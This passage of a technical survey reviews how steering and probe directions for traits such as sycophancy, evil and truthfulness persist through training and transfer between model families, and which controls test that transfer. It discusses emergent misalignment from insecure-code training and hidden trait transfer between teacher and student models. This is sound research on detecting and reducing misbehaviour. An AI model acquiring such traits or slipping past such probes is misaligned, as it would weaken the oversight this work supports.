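However, a decoy built from two sets of dolphin prompts gave positive scores of similar size, so a positive score on such a probe is not specific to owls. Steering with the decoy did nothing. The chains also made it easier for the direction to survive than real development would, because every generation restarted from the original weights and no model was more than one round of training from them. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because more of those teachers' number sequences passed the filter.

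### What training changes

Pretraining changes a model's weights far more than later tuning does, so it is a harder test of whether a direction survives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist sooner, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text showing the trait.

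As with the different prompt formats, the earliest vectors still steered the finished chat model towards the trait despite having a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Vectors from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly. The experimenters scaled each steering vector relative to the length of the receiving model's activations, so differences in scale between checkpoints do not explain the trend.

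Sorting the text that produced the vectors into finer categories showed that its content changed during pretraining. Cruelty for its own sake became more common in the "evil" text, and the "sycophantic" text became less evasive. Post-training reduced the effect of some vectors without erasing it. Steering towards evil or sycophancy weakened mainly at the stage that trains on human preferences between answers. When the experiment was repeated on Apertus-8B, an independently trained model, most early vectors still worked after chat training, but the evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect.

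In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, such as a weather lookup, then matched each new request to the nearest average. In the Gemma and Llama base models, this method often identified the right tool even though the models wrote the call itself poorly. At middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when used to identify tools in its chat version, as did averages from the chat version when used on the base model.

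A separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well, so base and chat models may share little more here than the topic of the request. Steering is a better test. In the chat models, the difference between two tools' average activations partly aligned with the output weights that score the tools' names. At the last layer, steering with a direction built from those weights alone switched at least as many tool calls as steering with the difference in averages. At middle layers the difference in averages switched more, so it contains something beyond a preference for the tool's name.

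Both this study and Xu's suggest that instruction tuning mainly connects existing information to the output. The Qwen base models are an exception in both studies, as they were already fairly capable before chat training.

### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base and chat models to study the recognisable style of AI-written prose. Both kinds of model continued the same opening passages from human texts. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

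Their method has four steps:

1. Both models continue the same 25 passages, five each from essays, news, scientific abstracts, fiction and opinion pieces.
2. At each layer, the experimenters average the activations over all the generated tokens of each model, subtract the base average from the chat average, and scale the result to unit length.
3. For each layer's direction v, they delete v from the chat model's activations as it writes and run the detector on the output.
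4. They keep the direction that lowers the detection rate most and test it on 500 new passages.

In 8 of 11 chat models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and random directions did not have this effect. Two of the three other detectors also flagged less text from every model, so the layer search probably did not just find a quirk of Pangram. Directions computed from 100 passages had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.96 with those computed from 25, so sampling noise was small.

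The method hardly worked on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct or on a version of Tulu-3-8B, where the rate fell by less than 6 points. It did work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the eight successes, which comes from the same lineage as Tulu-3. The difference between Tulu-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct must come from the post-training recipe, or from how well a single direction captures the recipe's effect.

The contrast also mixes the effect of different weights with the effect of different text, because each model's activations come from text it wrote itself. Suppose the base model's average activation is (1, 1) on its own text and (3, 1) on the chat model's text, and the chat model's average on its own text is (3, 4). The method computes (3, 4) − (1, 1) = (2, 3). The (2, 0) part comes from the text, since the base model's average shifts by the same amount when it reads the chat model's text, and the remaining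 (0, 3) comes from the change in weights.

The part due to the text may not be a flaw in a study of style, since the style is in the text, but it weakens the claim that post-training leaves a signature inside the model. A base model reading the two kinds of prose might yield much the same direction. Running both models on both sets of continuations would separate the part due to the text from the part due to the model. Vo and colleagues avoided the problem by reading every model's activations at the end of the same prompts, before the model had written anything.

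Deleting v can also remove more than training added. If the average component along v is 5 in the base model and 8 in the chat model, deletion sets it to 0, well below the base model's value. Blank and colleagues instead replaced a student's component with the one the original model had on the same text, which undid only what training had changed. This removed more than half of the trait.

Even on identical text, a checkpoint contrast includes everything that training changed on average, such as answer length, formatting and the drift that Hunter and colleagues found in all 24 of their fine-tuned copies. Blank and colleagues reduced these shared changes by training students on several traits and subtracting the students' average shift from each student's own. Each student's remaining shift still matched its own teacher's shift, and its cosines with the other teachers' shifts were typically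 near zero. With only one chat model per base model, there is no average to subtract.

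## How is a direction carried into another family, and how much survives?

Researchers cannot copy a direction from Llama-3.1-8B into Gemma-3-12B, because an activation has 4,096 entries in the first model and 3,840 in the second. Equal widths would not help, because separately pretrained models have unrelated axes. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) tested copying from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, which were pretrained separately but both have 4,096 entries. On two-option questions, unsteered Llama 3.1 assigned 20% to 82% probability to the answer that showed the trait, depending on the trait. With vectors copied from Llama 2, it assigned 48–55% for all seven traits, so it was choosing almost at random.

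Carrying a direction into another model family requires a map, which researchers fit by comparing how the two models process the same texts. In the best-controlled study so far, a mapped probe kept most of its accuracy in the new family, while a mapped steering vector typically kept about two-thirds of its effect.

### Three ways to fit a map

The maps below all start from paired activations. Researchers run the same unlabelled texts through models A and B and record one activation per text from each model. If they read only the last token, it doesn't matter that the two models split text into tokens differently.

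Ridge regression finds a matrix M and an offset b that predict B's activation from A's:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Ridge regression chooses the matrix M that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, α times the sum of M's squared entries. The matrix from Llama to Gemma has nearly 16 million entries, and without the penalty it would fit noise in the texts. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half, and chose α on 3,200 further texts.

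The map from B back to A needs its own fit because it is not the inverse of the map from A to B. Suppose each model's activation had a single entry with variance 1, and the two entries had a correlation of 0.7. The best prediction of either entry from the other would multiply by 0.7. Regression shrinks whatever it can't predict well, so mapping from A to B and back would multiply by 0.49 instead of 1.

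The orthogonal Procrustes map, which Choi and colleagues applied to truth probes, allows only rotations and reflections. It therefore preserves lengths and angles, apart from any dimensions lost when one model is smaller. The calculation is the same as theirs, except that it starts from the cross-covariance C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ, summed over texts after subtracting each model's average activation.

The third method describes each model by its activations on a fixed set of anchor prompts. Kim and Han took 20 prompts from each of 15 benchmarks, 300 in all, and proceeded as follows:

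1. In each model, they subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor activation and scaled the results to length 1. These are the rows of a matrix Â.
2. They described a direction v in a source model by the 300 numbers Âv, its cosines with the anchors.
3. They averaged these lists over several source models to get one list, c.
4. In a new model, they rebuilt a direction as Âᵀc, a weighted sum of that model's own anchor activations with the 300 numbers as weights.

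With a single source model, steps 2 and 4 together multiply v by Â_BᵀÂ_A, which is the cross-covariance C computed on the rescaled anchor activations. Ridge regression multiplies v by C(C_AA + αI)⁻¹, where C_AA is the corresponding matrix for model A alone. Apart from overall scale, the anchor method is therefore equivalent to ridge regression with a very large penalty, so it does not correct for activations varying more along some axes than others.

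That can distort a direction even between identical models. Suppose A and B are the same model, with activations that have variance 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second. Ignoring the rescaling of each anchor, the anchor method turns (1, 1) into (4, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the original. Ridge regression with a small penalty and the Procrustes map would both return (1, 1). Kim and Han acknowledge that step 4 is not an exact inverse of step 2.

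### One rule for steering, another for probing

Steering moves an activation. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, its mapped version moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

The offset cancels, so a steering direction goes through the forward map M.

A probe turns an activation into a score, w · h_A. To get that score from B's activation, we first have to estimate what A's activation would have been, which takes the reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c:

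w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The last term is the same for every text, so it does not affect the AUROC. The mapped probe is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map, applied to w.

For example, suppose M = diag(2, 0.5) and the relation is exact, so N = diag(0.5, 2). The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) when carried over as a steering direction and (0.5, 2) when carried over as a probe, and the cosine between them is 0.47. The activation (3, 1) scores 4 on A's probe, (1, 1). In B the same text has the activation (6, 0.5), and the probe (0.5, 2) again gives 4, whereas (2, 0.5) would give 12.25.

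The two rules agree if M only rotates the space and rescales it evenly. They also agree for the anchor method, because its forward map is the transpose of its reverse map. The method therefore uses one vector for both jobs, which would be wrong for at least one of them if the real relation between the models stretched some axes and shrank others, as diag(2, 0.5) does.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had already used both rules to move sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, between models of different sizes. Each feature has one vector for detecting it, which goes through the reverse map, and one for writing it back, which goes through the forward map. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, depart from these rules by adding the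 offset b in their formula for mapping a steering vector. As written, that formula would push the steered model in the same irrelevant direction whatever the concept, and a vector and its negative would no longer map to opposites.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect of transferring directions with the wrong rule. Probes transferred with the forward map, the wrong rule for probes, kept 62–87% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC in the eight cases where the target was Llama or Qwen, compared with 81–91% under the right rule. In the four cases where the target was Gemma, they kept between −10% and 17%. Mean differences transferred with the probe rule steered less well than those transferred with the steering rule in all twelve cases, and those from Gemma had almost no effect or a slightly negative one. Gemma probably shows the largest effects because its activations vary far more along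 some axes than others, which makes the results of the two rules differ more.

### Orthogonal directions after the map

If we orthogonalise a warmth vector against a sycophancy vector in Llama and then carry both into Gemma, the two may overlap heavily in Gemma. For example, the steering directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but the linear map diag(2, 0.5) takes them to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.88. Treated as probes, the same vectors become (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), whose cosine is −0.88.

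The remedy is to repeat the orthogonalisation in the target model. In this example, removing the second mapped direction from the first leaves a remainder 0.47 times as long as the first, so rescaling it to the original length would roughly double any error from the map.

If a probe and a steering direction are orthogonal in A, an exact map keeps them orthogonal in B, because each is mapped by its own rule. The probe (1, −1) becomes (0.5, −2), and its dot product with the mapped steering direction (2, 0.5) is 1 − 1 = 0. In principle, a researcher could therefore find a steering direction in one model that raises warmth without raising the score on a sycophancy probe, then carry both to another model. Fitted maps are not exact inverses of each other, so in practice the dot product will only be close to zero.

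How much this matters depends on how far real maps are from rotations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested this with directions for single words. A word's direction at a given layer is the push that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the experimenters fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others. They steered the target model with each mapped vector and compared the effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target's own vector.

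| Map | Correlation with the target's own vector, middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation plus rescaling by each model's own variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation recovered 92% of what the best linear map achieved, and rescaling accounted for nearly all of the rest. Real maps between these models therefore stretch some axes, but much less than diag(2, 0.5) does. This result is for word directions and a map fitted on word directions, so it may not hold for a map fitted on activations or for a trait like sycophancy.

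The experimenters also give a reason why the angles inside a model are not arbitrary. Current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. The next layer could undo a rotation of the space, but not an uneven stretch, which would change the lengths of different activations by different factors. The argument applies to each model separately, and the experimenters accept that it cannot explain why two independently trained models should differ by approximately a rotation.

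### Maps within a family and maps fitted on the concept

Most of the 2025 studies moved directions from a small model to a larger one in the same family. Chen and colleagues did this for Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, training the forward and reverse maps together and penalising them when they failed to undo each other. They tested each map by running text through the first part of the small model, mapping the activations, and letting the large model finish. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the average prediction error was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The large model could not recover information that the small model had not represented. A linear map can't add information either, since its outputs from Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions span at most 2,304 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584.

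Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and transferred to Pythia-160M without retraining was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Vectors for answering in a given European language, built from 100 translated sentence pairs, were transferred between the two Gemma models. For some languages the mapped vector worked about as well as the target model's own, and for others it hardly worked. More common languages tended to do better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

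Bello and colleagues mapped steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and compared them with the larger model's own vectors on a set of two-option questions. They report that the answer scores under the two kinds of steering are highly correlated. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the questions have different scores even without steering. A question that the model strongly answers "yes" to will tend to score high under either vector, and at zero steering strength the correlation would be exactly 1. Correlating the changes caused by steering would be more informative.

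Both groups left transfer between families as an open question. Bello and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to models that share a tokeniser and training data, and describe the tokeniser as a major obstacle to extending it.

Huang and colleagues mapped vectors for eleven concepts across model families, using Llama 2 7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the seven traits with two-option questions, all 42 results from mapped vectors were within 2.1 percentage points of those from the target model's own vectors. For survival instinct in Llama 2, for example, the model's own vector raised the probability of the answer showing the trait from 33.9% to 60.0%, as did the vectors mapped from Qwen2 and Llama 3.1.

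That agreement is probably not evidence that the direction transfers. Huang and colleagues fitted each map by unpenalised least squares on the same texts that defined the concept. If there are fewer texts than activation entries, which is likely with a few hundred pairs and about 4,000 entries, the fit can reproduce all the target's activations on those texts exactly. The mean difference is a weighted sum of those activations, so the mapped vector would equal the target's own by construction, even if the two models had nothing in common.

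Their second experiment avoids this problem by fitting the map on one concept's texts and applying it to another concept's vector. They report that such maps still work, and that vectors from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model can steer a 7-billion-parameter one. A map that works across concepts is much better evidence of a common structure, but the texts for all seven traits use the same two-option format, and a map could fit that format and little else.

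### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Sadeghi and Becker improve on this work in two ways. They fitted the maps on neutral text unrelated to the concepts, and they moved both probes and steering vectors between the same models, so the two kinds of transfer can be compared. They tested each mapped probe against the target model's own best probe, and each mapped mean difference against the target's own mean difference when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

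The table gives the share that survived transfer. For probes, this is the share of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5, and for steering, it is the share of the target's own steering effect.

| From → to | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
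| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes kept 81–91% and mean differences 44–93%, and the probe did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count 0.8 or more as strong sharing and less than 0.5 as weak sharing. By that rule, only three comparisons are conclusive. Truthfulness is shared for probing only from Llama to Gemma, and sentiment is shared for both probing and steering when carried into Qwen from either of the other models. The other nine are inconclusive, mostly because the steering share falls between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the difference between probes and steering vectors a tendency.

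Part of the difference comes from the scale, because an AUROC close to 1 barely falls when a probe gets noticeably worse. Suppose a target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between the classes. A mapped probe with a third less separation would still have an AUROC of about 0.90, keeping 84% of the original's above-chance score. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the gaps instead, the probes kept 65–79% of the gap and beat steering in nine comparisons instead of eleven. These nine included all six pairs for truthfulness but only three for sentiment.

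Clearer support comes from a third concept, which separates questions a model answers correctly at least once in six attempts from questions it never gets right. Mapped probes kept 89–96% of the above-chance AUROC, and mapped mean differences kept 30–79% of their effect on how often the model declined to answer when it was unsure. Here the probes did better in all six pairs on either scale.

The maps may cause some of the loss in steering. They explained 48–70% of the variance in new neutral texts but only 13–47% in the concept texts. The fit was worst for truthfulness, which also lost more of its steering effect. Within a single concept, however, a better fit did not go with better steering. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma had the best fit of the six and the largest loss in steering. The variance explained is an average over thousands of dimensions, so it is a poor measure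 of how well a map carries over the concept's direction.

A mapped vector can also work without resembling the target model's own vector. For sentiment, the mean differences mapped into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie along axes unrelated to sentiment. In the other ten comparisons, the cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.81.

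The twelve comparisons come from three models, so they are not independent. Each model is in two of the three pairs, so one unusual model affects eight of the twelve.

### Ten axes described by 300 prompts

Kim and Han ran a broader test on ten concepts in five models from different families (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B). For each concept in each model, they extracted a mean difference from 100 pairs of prompts and listed its cosines with the anchors, then compared these lists between models. The average cosine between two lists for the same concept was 0.79 among the first four models and 0.19 between Gemma and the others.

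Results vary widely around the average. The table shows nine of the concepts (the tenth concerns harmful requests), with average cosines for the six pairs among the first four models and for the four pairs that include Gemma. The last column gives the average AUROC when one of the first four models was held out and a probe trained on the other models' anchor coordinates was tested on it.

| Concept | Positive texts | Negative texts | Cosine, four families | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC on a new model |
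|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | school maths problems | exam questions outside maths | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | toxic comments | news articles | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Emotion | angry messages | joyful messages, same dataset | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic prompts | other prompts, same dataset | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Factual questions | exam questions | opinion-survey questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
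| Sentiment | positive reviews | negative reviews, same dataset | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Racial bias | biased items | unbiased items, same dataset | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Gender bias | biased items | unbiased items, same dataset | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Scientific reasoning | graduate science questions | exam questions outside science | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 |

The mean AUROC over all ten concepts was 0.95 for the first four models and 0.74 for Gemma. The probes needed only anchor activations from the new model, and their AUROC hardly depended on the number of anchors. With Mistral as the new model, the mean AUROC was 0.952 with 75 anchors and 0.959 with 600.

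For four of the ten concepts, however, the positive and negative texts come from different benchmarks. A probe that only separated news articles from online comments would score perfectly on "toxicity" in any model that distinguishes the two. The anchors may make this worse, because they include prompts from the benchmarks that supplied the school maths problems, the exam questions and the toxic comments. Kim and Han checked that no prompt appeared in both sets, but the sets could still share a format. Emotion and sentiment are probably the best guide to how well a concept transfers, because each takes its positive and negative texts from a single dataset of ordinary sentences. They have the two lowest scores.

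To keep the mismatched negative texts from helping, Kim and Han also trained a classifier on only the positive texts to identify which of the ten concepts a prompt belonged to. It was right 83% of the time on the first four models, compared with 10% for guessing. But the positive texts also mostly come from different benchmarks, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the benchmark. Its errors fit this explanation, since the two bias concepts come from a single benchmark and in Mistral the classifier labelled nearly all the texts for both as gender bias.

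Another weakness is the choice of layers. For each model, Kim and Han tried seven depths and kept the one where directions for the same concept agreed most across families. Because the 0.79 is the best result of this search, it would probably have been somewhat lower with layers fixed in advance. The search also used labelled prompts from every model, including the one that later served as the new, unlabelled model.

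The choice of layers made little difference to detection. When Kim and Han read all five models at the same relative depth, five-eighths of the way through, the mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.90 for the chosen layers. They also report that the cosines were stable across a broad range of middle layers, so the search probably did not raise the 0.79 by much. Choosing the layers on five concepts and computing the cosines on the other five would remove the remaining bias. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) avoids choosing a single layer by fitting maps between many layers of two models at once, and reports that this works better than matching layers by relative depth.

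*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives stronger evidence that anchor coordinates can carry information between models. It describes each prompt by its distances to 40 anchor prompts. A probe trained to tell eight topics apart in one model was right 65.9% of the time on new prompts in another model, compared with 72.4% in its own model and 12.5% by guessing. With only the part of the distances peculiar to each model, accuracy was 40.7% within the model and 9.1% in others, so the information that transferred was in the part the models shared. Topic is an easy target, though, and these results don't show much about whether traits like sycophancy would transfer.

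Kim and Han got results similar to Sadeghi and Becker's when they steered Mistral with directions rebuilt from the other four models, at strengths from −5 to 5. On a sentiment score from 0 to 1, the rebuilt direction moved the output by 0.23 over that range, Mistral's own direction by 0.50 and a random direction by 0.07. On a measure of anger minus joy, the shifts were 0.53, 1.17 and −0.12. The rebuilt directions thus had slightly less than half the effect of Mistral's own. Neither the rebuilt directions nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect on the two bias measures. Strong steering in any direction, including a random one, ruined the model's arithmetic.

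Gemma's poor results in the anchor study may be due more to the method than to the model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes carried into a newer Gemma model with ridge maps kept 86–91% of their above-chance AUROC, as much as probes carried into other models. The Jacobian-space study found Gemma 3 only a little less similar to other families in how it arranges words (0.66–0.71, against an average of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). Ridge regression corrects for axes along which activations vary a lot, but the anchor method doesn't. If a few such axes dominate Gemma's activations, its cosines with the anchors would mostly reflect those axes, whatever the concept. Repeating the anchor study with whitened activations would show how much of the gap remains.

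## How can one tell a real transfer from a general disturbance?

A mapped vector can change the target model's behaviour without transferring a concept, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction can change the behaviour being measured. For example, if steering makes a model less coherent, it may flatter less because less of what it says makes sense. Matched controls, such as random directions applied at the same strength, are meant to rule this out.

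### What a random push does

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards and away from events labelled "social". A random direction made such events less common, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. At the higher strength, the real direction raised the share of social events to 34 points above the level with the random direction when steering towards them, and lowered it to 25 points below when steering away. The experiment used only one random direction, so another might have had a larger or smaller effect.

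*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with 320 random directions. The vector raised the model's preference for the true answer by 4.23, and the random directions raised it by an average of 1.12, or 26.5% as much. A random direction v is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, −v, so if pushes along v and −v had opposite effects, the average over many draws would be about zero. The 1.12 must therefore come mostly from the disturbance itself, which moved the score the same way whichever sign the vector had.

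Sadeghi and Becker's mapped steering vectors kept between 44% and 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. If random directions had reached 26.5% in their experiments too, this would account for more than half of the lowest figure.

Reversing the vector is a simple first test, because a general disturbance tends to move the score the same way in both directions. The reversed sycophancy vector lowered the score by 3.90, about as much as the original vector raised it. Steering for hallucination failed this test in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a judge model score their free-text answers from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and so did steering away from it.

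### The controls and what each rules out

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Steers with a random vector of the same length | Any push of that length would do |
| Orthogonal direction | Steers with a vector at right angles to the real one | The effect does not need the real direction |
| Wrong layer | Uses the direction from another layer | Any direction taken from this model would do |
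| Wrong source model | Maps in a direction from a different model | Anything the map produces would do |
| Shuffled labels | Swaps positive and negative in a random half of the pairs, then extracts again | The texts and the formula produce the effect without the concept |
| Equal side effect | Adjusts each strength until all directions disturb unrelated text equally | The real direction wins by disturbing the model more |
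| Held-out data | Tests on texts that played no part in extraction, map fitting or tuning | The direction fits quirks of particular texts |

The orthogonal control adds little to the random one, because a random vector is almost orthogonal to the real direction. If one control passes and the other fails, the difference is probably due to variation between random draws.

The number of random directions drawn also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the real direction beats all of 20 random ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%, and any stronger claim requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Luo and colleagues first drew 100 directions of each of three kinds. After correcting for three comparisons, the smallest p-value they could have obtained was 3/101, or about 0.03. This was above their threshold of 0.01, so they repeated the test with 320.

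Equal length does not mean equal disturbance. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v, the average change in next-word probabilities on neutral text is approximately

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive those predictions are to movement in each direction. Suppose F has 0.16 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A push of length 1 gives κ = 0.08 along the first entry and 0.005 along the second, a sixteenfold difference. To make the side effects equal, the second push must be four times as long. Luo and colleagues chose every strength this way, on neutral prompts only, so the random directions' 26.5% is a comparison at equal side effects.

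They also measured how a direction's effect depended on its cosine with the real vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. A mapped vector could therefore keep most of the effect even if its direction differed substantially from the real vector's. These figures pool three kinds of control direction and come from one behaviour at one layer, so they may not hold exactly in other models.

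### Why shuffled labels can still give the right direction

Shuffling the labels is a less strict control than it seems, because the shuffled direction, once rescaled, often points along the real one or directly against it. This happens even though shuffling keeps the same texts and formula and is meant to remove only the concept.

Suppose each of 100 pair differences has a length of 3 along the concept and 4 in unrelated directions that vary from pair to pair. The real mean difference is about 3 long and points almost entirely along the concept. If each difference is given a random sign before averaging, the concept parts mostly cancel, leaving about 3/√100 = 0.3, and the unrelated parts leave about 0.4. This shuffled vector is about 0.5 long, so its cosine with the concept is typically about 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in absolute value. Rescaling it to the length of the real mean difference gives it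 a concept part of about 1.8, in either direction. Using more pairs doesn't lower the cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

In Luo and colleagues' data, the cosines of 320 shuffled directions with the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions, and a quarter of the shuffled directions' cosines were above 0.5. Four of the shuffled directions beat the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. The real vector therefore failed this control at the 0.01 level (p = 0.016) largely because the control contained near-copies of it, so the failure does not show that the vector lacks the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines next to the result, which needs no further runs of the model.

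For a mapped direction, the closest equivalent control is a map fitted on mismatched words. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses this control. It also excludes from the fitting set any word that shares a stem with a test word, so that a map can't score well on "running" just because it was fitted on "run".

### A study that passes most of the controls

For seven behaviours in each model, Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength, subject to a limit on lost accuracy in three general benchmarks. Raj then tested the 109 chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions. The probability of the intended answer shifted by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones, so the search had not inflated the effect.

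Random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels and random directions with equal side effects all averaged close to zero. This is consistent with the 26.5% above, because Raj's settings steer towards a behaviour about as often as away from it. A disturbance that always raises the score would count as a gain in one half and a loss in the other, so it would cancel out in the average. Directions from shuffled labels could also average zero while having large effects in opposite directions. The result shows that the real vectors determine which way the answer moves, but it is weaker evidence of how much any single control disturbs the model.

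Specificity can also differ between models under the same procedure. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a simple word task. In Llama, the vector for the correct task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the effects of four comparison vectors of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. The second model did not show the same specificity.

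### Insecure code in four small models

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) applied several of these controls to mapped directions. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also tends to misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed trained four chat models from different families on the same 6,000 or so examples of insecure code: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B.

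Syed computed the direction as a checkpoint contrast, averaging the activations of the trained and the original model at the last prompt token over 115 prompts and subtracting one average from the other. At the last layer, this direction separated the two versions with 99.6% accuracy in all four models. Syed then subtracted multiples of it from the trained model and counted "code spillover", the number of answers in which a pattern matcher found code or references to insecure code. The original models gave 4 such answers out of 115.

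For the transfer test, Syed fitted a ridge regression from one model's activations to another's, carried the direction across and repeated the steering. A direction counted as specific only if every control achieved less than half of its reduction. Six of the twelve mapped pairings had a substantial effect:

| Steered model | Direction from | Spillover before | Spillover after | Controls with at least half the effect |
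|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | itself | 70 | 32 | none |
| Llama | itself | 83 | 32 | none |
| Ministral | itself | 55 | 17 | none |
| Gemma | itself | 49 | 28 | random, in one of four draws |
| Qwen | Gemma | 70 | 27 | random, wrong source or layer |
| Llama | Qwen | 79 | 33 | all three |
| Llama | Gemma | 79 | 56 | all three |
| Llama | Ministral | 82 | 69 | all three |
| Ministral | Qwen | 55 | 30 | random, orthogonal |
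| Ministral | Gemma | 55 | 35 | all three |

When used in the model it came from, a direction cut spillover by 21 to 51 answers. The random and orthogonal controls changed it by at most 2, except in the borderline case of Gemma. Mapped directions cut it by 13 to 46, but in every case at least one control did about as well. Without controls, the direction mapped from Gemma would seem to work better on Qwen than Qwen's own.

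Syed concludes that directions are specific within a model and non-specific between models, but the first claim is better supported than the second. Random vectors did almost nothing to Qwen in the within-model test, yet in the mapped test a random vector removed at least half as much spillover as the mapped one. Both tests used the same model, layer and 70 starting answers, so the likeliest difference is the length of the random vectors, which Syed matched to whichever direction was being tested. The vectors in the mapped test were probably much longer, and at that strength a push in any direction reduces spillover. A mapped direction might still prove specific at a lower strength, and Syed could have tested this by matching the vectors' side effects on neutral text.

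Vector length may also explain what Syed calls donors and receivers. Gemma and Qwen supplied five of the six effective directions, and they have the largest measured gaps between their trained and original activations. Syed did not rescale the vectors, so those from Gemma and Qwen may have had more effect simply because they were longer. The receiving model matters too, since Llama responded to directions from all three other models and Gemma to none. In their work on disclosure vectors, Nguyen and colleagues found that the effect of a borrowed vector depended on how steerable the test setting was with its own vector, and hardly on the setting the borrowed vector came from.

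The control for training content is harder to trust. Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code with the same settings, and it gave no direction, with a separation accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0. But the gap between two sets of activations, measured along the difference between their averages, is zero only if the averages are identical. Training on thousands of examples almost always moves a model's activations a little, as it did in all 24 of Hunter and colleagues' copies. An adapter (the small set of added weights that holds the training) that failed to load would give exactly these numbers. If the control is sound, it shows that the direction reflects insecure code and not training in general, but only for Qwen.

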